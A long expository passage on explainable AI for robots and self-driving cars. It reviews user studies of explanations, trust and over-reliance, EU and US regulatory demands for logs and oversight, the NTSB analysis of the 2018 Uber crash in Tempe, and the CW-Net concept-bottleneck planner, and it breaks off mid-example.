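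These numbers are invented, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern with AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. With the plainest display it compared, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the richest, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The change is almost exactly what would happen if people agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% because most of the advice was correct, but they would have reached 75% by following all of it.

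### Watching a robot open medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared how several explanations affected trust and prediction. They taught a Baxter robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps that had to be pushed or pinched. Video doesn't show these forces well, so the researchers recorded 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with 26 force sensors.

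The robot learned two models from the demonstrations. One was an action grammar, a set of symbolic rules for which sequences of actions (such as grasp, push, twist and pull) open a bottle, with a probability for each alternative. The other was a haptic (touch) model, a neural module that translated the forces on the robot's gripper into a human equivalent and predicted what a person would do next. The robot combined both models to choose each action. Over 31 attempts at each of five bottles, it succeeded significantly more often with both than with either alone.

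The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the robot open a bottle in one video and fail to open it in another. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw a live display of the grammar's steps, the third saw a live display of the forces on the gripper, and the fourth saw both displays. The fifth group read a short text at the end of each video explaining why the robot had succeeded or failed.

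Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without an explanation and were asked at several points to predict the robot's next action from eight options.

| Explanation | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| grammar | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| grammar and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
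| text afterwards | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The grammar display raised both trust and prediction significantly, with or without the forces. The forces alone raised neither significantly. The text improved prediction but not trust, even though Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust. The text came after the robot had finished, while the displays ran alongside the video, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the timing.

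The evidence on prediction is stronger than the evidence on trust. With a strict correction for all ten comparisons between groups, the grammar display's effect on prediction would still be significant, but its effect on trust would not. Whether the higher trust was deserved is also unclear, because every group saw the same robot and the experiment did not test whether the people without explanations had underrated it.

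The grammar display did not fully explain the robot's choices, because the haptic model also influenced them. For the bottle with the pinch cap, the haptic model even did better than the grammar when each worked alone. Yet adding the forces to the display barely changed trust or prediction. People seem to have learned from the part of the robot's decision process that they could follow.

### Helping a robot that is stuck

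The owner of a household robot may have to help when it gets stuck, while the people in the bottle experiment only had to watch. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which explanations make helping easier for people without technical training. A simulated Fetch robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons, such as an object out of reach or a controller error.

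The explanations differed in whether they gave the cause of the failure and whether they mentioned the last successful step. The shortest only named the failed action: "Robot could not find the object." The fullest added that the robot had finished scanning the objects at its location and that the object it was looking for was hidden from view.

Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. The remaining 70 first diagnosed six failures without explanations, then twelve more with one of the four kinds of explanation or none. Explanations that gave the cause improved diagnosis significantly more than those that only named the action. The fullest explanations worked best overall and were especially helpful with internal faults, which people could not see in the images.

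People can be expected to identify a cause they have just read, so choosing the right remedy is a better test. The effects on that test were weaker, but people who knew the cause still improved more than those without an explanation. A symbolic layer is well suited to providing the cause, which is often a failed precondition such as "the object is within reach".

Das and colleagues also trained neural networks to write the fullest kind of explanation. For failures in an office, a setting not in the training data, the networks produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time on average. In a second study with 41 participants, explanations from the best network improved diagnosis about as much as handwritten ones, though the groups of 12 to 15 people were too small to rule out a difference. The scores combine correct and incorrect explanations, so they don't show whether people noticed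 when the network named the wrong cause.

### Novices and experts in Minecraft

Reading an explanation takes attention away from the task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect in the computer game Minecraft, where a person built a house while a software teammate fetched materials. The teammate chose its actions with small decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions that lead to actions.

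Participants saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the teammate's current choice, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. The displayed tree controlled the teammate, so the explanation was faithful. In the first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. Both explanations helped them understand the teammate's decisions, but only the tree significantly helped them predict its behaviour.

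In the second study, 30 people played the game themselves. Novices built the house faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but they were not faster with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed the teammate's guesses about what they were doing as well as the teammate's own decisions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected the teammate to behave sensibly, so reading the explanations hindered them more than it helped.

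Across both groups, players still rated the teammate with the tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the one without an explanation. The speed results are tentative, because there were only 13 novices and 17 experts, and the researchers divided them into these groups after seeing how fast each person built alone. But the results suggest that a display that improves prediction for someone with nothing else to do may slow down someone who is busy.

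Newer robot studies have also found limited benefits. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people preferred more detailed explanations of how a robot avoided objects, but of the four rating differences the paper describes, only the one for completeness remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) tested whether four kinds of information about a robot helped people predict whether it would succeed. Only one significantly improved their predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time.

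### Checking emails and sparrows by their concepts

A much larger experiment tested concept bottlenecks, the design CW-Net uses for driving, where researchers have also tested it on participants. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. For each task, a model detected six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird, and calculated its answer from them.

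Each participant judged ten items, and the model's answer was wrong for two of them. One group had no support, and a second saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected. The fourth could also change those concepts. Someone who saw stripes that the model had missed could click on "striped chest" and see whether the answer changed. The table shows how often people gave the correct final answer.

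| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| answer only | 81% | 79% |
| answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better than people without support and scored slightly above the model's 80%. But they did not do significantly better in either task than people who saw only the model's answer. Fixed concepts did help people resist wrong advice about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw these concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. In the sparrow task, this difference was not significant.

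With the sparrows, participants who could change the concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected ones but only 5% of the correct ones. They answered correctly in 88% of cases where they had changed a concept and 79% where they hadn't. The email concepts are vaguer, and changing them made no significant difference to accuracy.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's score on sparrows to 86%, barely significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is less reliable than the others because people who choose to click may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference with the emails, but careful people might benefit only where the concepts are clear.

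Seeing concepts did not raise trust in the model. People who used concepts they could change were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the answer. The system was wrong on two items in ten, so some extra caution may have been appropriate.

The participants also could not see everything that influenced the model. The screen showed each concept only as present or absent, but the model used the exact strength of each detection. Bogani and colleagues told them that the same combination of concepts could therefore lead to different answers. The self-driving car that overtook a van but waited behind a queue had the same problem.

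### Making wrong advice easier to reject

Explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations increased people's understanding of an AI system and their trust in it, but also increased their over-reliance on it. In an experiment in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Links to sources helped people accept the correct suggestions and reject the incorrect ones.

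*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a family healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to follow the robot, and their most common explanation was that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. The study calls this overtrust, although believing the robot would be reasonable if its records were more reliable than people's memories. Participants were no more critical when the robot communicated with high transparency than with low transparency.

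Bad explanations can instead make people rely on a system too little. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which a self-driving car drove equally well in every condition but made different numbers of errors in its explanations. As the errors increased, average confidence in its driving fell from 5.16 to 3.68 and then to 2.84. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), an earlier paper on this work, found that the difficulty and potential harm of a situation affected confidence more when there were a few errors than when there were none.

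People had good reason to lose confidence if the faulty explanation came from a layer that also decides what the car does, because the error is then a sign that the car is acting on something false. If the layer only narrates those decisions, the error may have nothing to do with the driving, and a person might take over from a car that was driving well.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes getting people to consider the evidence themselves from helping them judge how reliable the system is. Cognitive forcing is one way to get people to consider the evidence, for example by making the operator decide before she sees the robot's proposal. Another is to present reasons for and against each option. For the screw, the robot could report that the design data specify an M3 thread for the hole but that it has no source for the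 type of screw head.

The robot can also show its uncertainty. *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that this helps people judge an automated vehicle's abilities more accurately. For example, the operator could read that the screw's thread is M3 "with confidence 0.70", but this helps only if the number is calibrated.

According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The explanation "Both threads are M3" does neither. If the robot adds that the screw's thread size came from the camera and is the least certain fact, the operator knows what to measure and can do it in seconds. This is probably the best reason to show derivations to the people who oversee robots.

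Explanations could also be used for training. The bottle experiment was a form of training, since participants made their predictions after the displays had gone. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people improved at two games after a session with concept-based explanations, but each group had only 15 people. Practice may help even without explanations. Participants in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* missed fewer necessary corrections in the second half of the experiment. Training should include some wrong advice so that operators can practise rejecting incorrect derivations.

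### Who needs to know what, and when

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) distinguishes explanations given before, during and after the event they explain. The right time and amount of detail depend on what the reader can still do about the event.

| Reader | Decision | Time available | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| passenger | whether to worry, or to change the request | seconds to minutes | why the car isn't doing what they expect |
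| safety driver | whether and how to take over | seconds | the hazard and the action needed |
| surgeon | whether to let the robot continue | a pause before the next step | the planned step and the facts in doubt |
| patient | whether to agree to treatment or follow advice | minutes to days | risks, alternatives and who can stop the robot |
| engineer | what to repair | hours or days | the full derivation, with sources and images |

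*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car that takes passengers' requests, such as to drive faster, and explains its actions. In a qualitative evaluation, explanations were useful when the car departed from a request for safety reasons but added little when it made small changes in speed. One explanation mentioned a traffic light ahead, which helps the passenger understand why the car is slowing down, but ended with "Your safety is my top priority!", which can only increase trust.

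The safety driver has the least time to take in an explanation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. The time budget runs from the request until the system disengages. If the budget is seven seconds and the driver needs four to take over, the remaining three are enough for about seven spoken words at a normal pace. That is long enough for "Cyclist ahead, brake" but not for the rule about minimum gaps. The driver can listen and move at the same time, but a longer message would still draw attention away from the road.

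*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers may rate takeover information more highly without being more aware of the situation, and recommends evaluating the takeover itself.

A surgeon usually knows more about the operation than the robot does, so a general account of its reasoning could distract her, as the explanations seem to have distracted the Minecraft experts. An explanation is useful to her if she can dispute it. If the robot is about to cut and has identified a structure as a vein with a confidence of 0.70, she needs to know that before the cut so that she can look for herself.

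Patients often can't check the robot's reasoning, but they may be able to check its evidence. Suppose a care robot tells a patient that she has already taken her evening tablets, and she remembers otherwise. The robot can't settle the question by citing a rule about doses, but it might by showing her a time-stamped picture of her taking them. If it has no picture, she should know that before she decides whether to believe the robot.

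The engineer can read two hundred lines if necessary. She also needs details that are useless to the others, such as the old torque table. The robot has to store these details when it acts, even if nobody asks for them until something goes wrong.

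## What regulators and investigators ask for

An engineer repairing a robot can use the full derivation. The fifth premise of the argument for a symbolic layer is that regulators and accident investigators can too. They often ask for "transparency" or "explainability", but these words cover at least five different demands, and a derivation meets some much better than others.

### Five demands on one robot

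Suppose a robot at the entrance of an emergency department asks patients about their symptoms, measures their pulse and decides how soon each needs a doctor. It tells a man with chest pain to wait, and an hour later he collapses.

| Demand | Who makes it | Question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| reasons for the affected person | the patient | Why did I have to wait? |
| information for the operator | the hospital, before using the robot | What can it judge, and how often is it wrong? |
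| means of oversight | the nurse on duty | How can I notice a bad decision and reverse it? |
| records of events | the investigator | What did it measure and decide, and when? |
| evidence of safety | the regulator | How often will robots like this make such mistakes? |

The robot's derivation might be that the pain is mild, the pulse is 88, and a patient with mild pain and a normal pulse can wait. The patient and the investigator can use this derivation, and the hospital and the nurse benefit from knowing the rule it applies. The regulator learns little from it, because one derivation doesn't show how often the robot mistakes severe pain for mild pain.

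### Which EU duties reach which robots

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that these systems can log events automatically. Article 13 requires information that lets the deployer (the organisation using the system) interpret its output, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it runs. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex sets different dates and routes for different products.

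| High-risk system | How Articles 12 to 14 reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| system for a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients | directly | 2 December 2027 |
| medical device that needs an outside safety assessment | directly | 2 August 2028 |
| machinery, including most factory robots | through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |
| car | through future vehicle rules | none fixed |

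For machinery, the European Commission must write requirements that reflect those of the AI Act. A&O Shearman's law firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that for cars, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes technical rules. A car maker therefore has no direct duty under Article 12 of the Act to keep a log.

The duties have exceptions even where they apply directly. A manufacturer that sold at least one unit of a robot model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equivalent protection, which could reduce the duties for medical devices. According to A&O Shearman, software that serves only convenience or quality control is not a safety component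 unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A rule that only protects screw threads would probably not count as a safety component.

None of these provisions requires a symbolic method. The Omnibus does mention symbolic AI, in a list of codes that organisations assessing high-risk systems use to state which technologies they are competent to assess. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and search-based systems, and another covers machine learning on images and video. A robot with a symbolic layer over a vision network would presumably need an assessor with both competences, so the layer could complicate its approval.

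### Reasons for the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to giving people a right to an explanation of a robot's decision. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies when a deployer makes a decision about a person based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

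The right covers only some of the uses listed in Annex III. An unofficial guide, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, notes that the right excludes safety components in road traffic and other critical infrastructure. The man with chest pain could use it, because the list includes systems that sort emergency patients. It would not cover a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or a worker hurt by a factory robot, unless the machine also served a listed use.

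It is less clear when the duty to explain begins. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and a hospital could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

Data protection law already gives a similar right when a computer makes a significant decision about someone without human involvement. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this right requires (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed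 description of every step would not.

This ruling concerned credit, not robots, but it fits a symbolic layer well. A two-hundred-line derivation would fail the court's test, but an explanation could pass by giving the smallest change of facts that would reverse the decision. For example, the hospital might tell the man that he would have seen a doctor at once if the robot had recorded his pain as severe. The words "actually applied" also in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible reason that a language model invented afterwards would not meet this requirement, even if the patient understood it well.

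The symbolic layer can't explain why a neural module classified a patient's pain as mild. It also can't describe the robot's role in the hospital's decision if, say, a nurse approved every result without looking, so the hospital has to explain that role itself.

People injured by a robot will often rely on liability law. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A stored derivation of the robot's decision could help either side, since it might show that the robot followed its rules or that a rule was dangerous.

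### What operators need to know and be able to do

Article 13 mainly covers the instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a manufacturer can comply even if its robot gives no reasons for individual actions.

A symbolic layer makes some of these instructions easier to write. The manufacturer can list the predicates the robot uses and the rules that connect them, and a hospital can see that no rule uses the patient's age. But the accuracy figures have to come from tests of the neural modules with real patients.

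The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, goes further. Under its ergonomic principles, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy should, where relevant, tell operators comprehensibly what it is going to do and why. A planner can do this before each step: "I am going to tighten the screw because it is in the hole and the threads match." The regulation does not prescribe a planner, though, or provide a test of whether the stated reason caused the action. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold the machine. The Omnibus has not suspended these requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that the existing safety requirements still apply in full, although harmonised standards for AI under the regulation do not exist yet.

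Medical device rules put more weight on performance than on explaining decisions. EU device law requires software manufacturers to show that their software is reliable, manage its risks and carry out a clinical evaluation, but it gives patients no general right to the logic behind an individual output. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also focuses on describing the model, its data and its tested performance.

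Under one exemption in US law, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that applied written rules to a typed list of symptoms might qualify. Software that analyses medical images or signals cannot, so adding a symbolic layer over a surgical robot's cameras would not exempt the robot.

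IEEE 7001, published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, is the most specific voluntary standard on explanations. It sets levels of transparency for several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires little more than documentation. At level 3, users can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. A symbolic layer suits both levels, but the standard allows any technique that achieves them.

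Regulators ask for means of oversight as well as information. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system can interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A symbolic layer helps by giving that person specific facts to correct. For example, the nurse can change "mild pain" to "severe pain", and the robot will apply its rules to the new fact. A single neural network that maps the patient's voice and pulse directly to a waiting time has no such fact to correct, although it can still have a stop button.

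But the layer doesn't give the nurse the time or motivation to check. Explanations can even increase over-reliance, so a manufacturer that adds them to satisfy Article 14 might make oversight worse.

### What the recorder has to keep

Investigators need a record from the time of the event. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs that help to identify risky situations and monitor the system in use, and companies must keep them for at least six months. The Act does not require the logs to include reasons for the system's decisions. The Machinery Regulation comes closer to requiring this. For software that performs a safety function in a self-evolving machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decision process and keep the data for a year. Authorities can request the data to check that the machine complies with the regulation.

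UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to store events such as switching the system on, starting an emergency manoeuvre or asking the driver to take over, with the time and, where appropriate, a reason. The reasons for asking the driver to take over are broad categories such as a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure, so an investigator would learn that an unplanned event occurred, but not that the car had mistaken a shadow for a barrier. In January 2026, a UN expert group approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which combines data recording with a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring on the road.

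In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The reports describe the circumstances and injuries, but companies don't have to explain the software's decisions. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 creates special inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what happened and reduce future risks, not to assign blame. A record of the car's decisions would help them, but the Act does not specify a reasoning method for the car.

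A symbolic layer has a practical advantage here because its records are small. At one byte per number and 30 images a second, a camera like the kitchen robot's produces about 100 gigabytes an hour before compression. A list of 100 facts at 20 bytes each, stored ten times a second, takes 72 megabytes an hour. The investigator needs the images to check the facts, but the images' size makes it tempting to delete them and keep only the facts. Proposals for robot flight recorders, such as the "ethical black box", involve the same choice about what to keep.

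### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
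| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The NTSB also set out the design rules behind these predictions. The software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded that object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

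These rules give a simplified derivation for the moment 2.6 seconds before impact. The software classifies the object as a bicycle. Its previous classification was different, so its earlier positions don't count. Without them, the software predicts that the object will stand still, and since it isn't in the car's path, there is no reason to brake for it.

Another set of rules explains the last second. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an imminent collision that it could avoid only by braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, without alerting the operator. When the second was over, the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits. For that case, Uber had designed it to sound a warning and slow down gradually, rather than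 brake fully to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The records therefore explain most of the steps from symbols to action, but not why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. One passage of the NTSB report attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed the software for jaywalkers. But the report also describes how the software handled pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it must have been able to recognise them there. A later passage says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

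To answer the question, someone would have had to intervene in the perception software, such as by removing the bicycle from the sensor data and rerunning the software. Uber did rerun the data, but with a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber stated that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, but it also contained other changes. The result suggests that the revised software would have avoided the crash, but it does not show which change made the difference or why the old version had failed to recognise her.

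Besides the software's decisions, the investigation examined the operator's behavior and Uber's safety practices. The operator was supposed to watch the road, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any explanation to help her. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how attentive the remaining one was. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

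In its six recommendations, the NTSB called for safety assessments, review of applications for testing and better safety management. It did not ask for cars that explain their decisions. The derivation would have been valuable to the investigators as one piece of evidence among many.

### Evidence that the system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one. The manufacturer states a claim, such as "the car does not hit pedestrians at crossings more often than a careful driver", divides it into smaller claims and supports each with tests, analysis or data from the road. The standard does not prescribe a particular technology.

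A symbolic layer can support some of the smaller claims unusually well. Suppose a car must stop whenever a pedestrian is on a crossing. It can fail because the predicate "pedestrian" is wrong, because the rules don't lead to a stop, or because the brakes don't carry out the command. For one encounter with a pedestrian,

P(failure) ≤ P(wrong predicate) + P(wrong rules) + P(failed control)

An engineer may be able to prove that the rules always lead to a stop, which reduces the middle term to zero. If perception misses one pedestrian in 100,000 and the brakes fail once in a million stops, the total can still be as high as 1.1 in 100,000. Perception errors, which the proof does not reduce, account for ten elevenths of that.

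Some people argue that regulators should focus less on reasons and more on results. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long used effective treatments without knowing how they work, and that accuracy established by careful testing matters more than an explanation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act takes a similar approach. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard a car could meet without explaining its decisions.

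The Tempe fleet illustrates the main difficulty with relying on results. According to the NTSB, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times before the crash, or roughly 560,000 miles. American drivers cause or suffer about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If the test cars had the same death rate r, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be

e^(−rn) = e^(−0.0067) ≈ 99.3%

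A car ten times as dangerous would still have about a 93.5% chance of driving that distance without a death, so a record without deaths is almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below the human one, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Large fleets can drive that far, and Waymo's driverless taxis had passed 100 million miles by mid-2025. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a company can compare injury rates much sooner. But after a major software update, miles driven with the old software may not count.

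The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued, also in 2019, that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, and that an explanation added to an unreadable model can misdescribe what the model does. Readable rules also let people find a danger before it shows up in the statistics. For example, a reviewer reading Uber's rule about discarding an object's history could have asked what happens to a pedestrian whose class keeps changing, and found the problem without any driving. But someone has to ask that question. Uber's engineers presumably knew their own rules, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers even though the software didn't account for them.

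Rudin's position is harder to apply to perception, because nobody has written a short list of readable rules that recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does. If a regulator has to choose between a car with a complete derivation for every action and one that kills half as many people, the second is better for the public. Those who prefer reasons can still object that the average may hide a group the car endangers, such as people pushing bicycles at night. Separate statistics for that group would answer the objection, but only if someone thought to collect them, and a readable list of classes might prompt somebody to do so.

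The two kinds of evidence are also useful for different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to allow ten thousand cars on the road needs failure rates above all. An investigator can't use a failure rate to find the cause of a single crash, and an engineer can't use it to decide which rule to change.

### Marking guarantees and estimates

A record that mixes proven steps with guesses can make the guesses look proven. To prevent this, Rombach and colleagues propose an audit record for language models that assess quality problems in drug manufacturing. It would combine the symbolic trace, the neural part's evidence and the results of formal checks, and mark which parts the system's structure guarantees and which are best-effort estimates.

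In one design, a symbolic process model decides when the language model has to classify a problem as minor, major or critical. The software checks that the answer is one of these three words and that a problem classified as critical leads to a report to the authorities. If a check fails, the software sends the task back with a description of the error. But if the language model misclassifies a critical problem as minor, the answer still passes because "minor" is an allowed word, so the record has to mark the classification as an estimate.

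The same format could work for a robot. If a symbolic layer had made the Tempe car's predictions, a simplified record from 2.6 seconds before impact might contain the following entries.

| Entry | Mark | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| lidar and camera data | recording | confirm that the files are complete and unaltered |
| the object is a bicycle | estimate | compare with the recordings |
| its class has changed, so its earlier positions don't count | guaranteed by the rules | run the rules again |
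| it will stand still | guaranteed by the rules | run the rules again, and compare with where it went |
| no braking is necessary | guaranteed by the rules | run the rules again |

The fourth entry shows how the marking can mislead. Its prediction followed with certainty from the rules but was badly wrong, so a reader who took "guaranteed" to mean "true" would trust the wrong part of the record. The record should therefore list the estimates that each guarantee depends on. As with the torque table, it must also include the rules as they stood at the time.

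The marks could also affect what the system does. Rombach and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in the neural part should trigger a request for human approval, even for tasks the system normally completes alone. In the hospital, an uncertain estimate of pain would send the patient to the nurse. A car at 44 miles per hour can't wait for approval, so it would have to slow down.

Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment, so it's unknown whether auditors would find more errors with such a record. They also acknowledge a conflict between what software can guarantee and what people want to know. Software can easily verify that a field contains an allowed word, but not that a proposed correction removes the real cause of a problem. In Tempe, software could have guaranteed that the object's class was always one of the four Uber had defined, but the investigators wanted to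 know why that class was never "pedestrian".

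## Tests on self-driving vehicles

Investigators in Tempe learned only after the crash that the car's software had never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a robotaxi developer, have built a display that can reveal some errors of this kind while the car is moving. Their system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), shows a safety driver the named concepts on which a neural planner bases its decisions, such as "close to cyclist". *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described the first tests on a real car, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

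### Replacing the planner's last layer

Motional's car has separate software for perception, planning and control. Perception gives the planner a description of the scene, including other road users, the map and the route. The planner is a neural network that learned from 80 hours of expert human driving, and it chooses a trajectory in four steps:

1. A generator proposes several candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
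2. An encoder compresses the scene into a list of numbers, h.
3. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate τᵢ into another list of numbers, zᵢ.
4. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a single number, rᵢ, which is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving.

The car follows the candidate with the highest reward:

rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ)), and the chosen trajectory is τ_m, where m = argmaxᵢ rᵢ

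The numbers in zᵢ have no names, so the planner can't give a reason for the winning reward. CW-Net replaces R with two new layers. A concept classifier, C, turns zᵢ into a value for each named concept, and a new reward layer, R′, calculates the reward from those values alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The car then follows the candidate with the highest r′ᵢ. CW-Net is a concept bottleneck because zᵢ can affect the choice only through the concepts.

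Kenny and colleagues trained the new layers without changing the rest of the network. They trained the classifier on scenes with concept labels, and the reward layer to prefer the same trajectories as the original planner. The training data contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

The new layers made little difference to the driving. Kenny and colleagues tested the planner with and without them on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, in simulations where the car's own movements affect what happens next. In the 2024 version of the study, every driving measure changed by less than 1%. The planner with the new layers also kept the original's weaknesses, such as some trouble setting off from a stop.

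The two planners may make different decisions in some scenes even though their average scores differ little. One might brake unnecessarily at a junction and the other on a bend, yet their overall scores could be the same. So although CW-Net's concepts explain the decisions of the planner that contains it, an engineer can't assume that they also explain the original planner's.

### Reading the percentages

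The safety driver sees the concepts as percentages, next to a map of detected objects and the planned trajectory. The planner chooses between candidates, so a concept affects the choice only if it helps one candidate more than another. The concept with the highest percentage may therefore not be the main reason for the car's action.

In this example with invented numbers, the planner must choose between stopping and driving on, and the reward is a weighted sum of two concepts.

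| | Weight | Stop | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to another vehicle | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| approaching stopped vehicle | 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| reward | | 3.4 | 3.0 |

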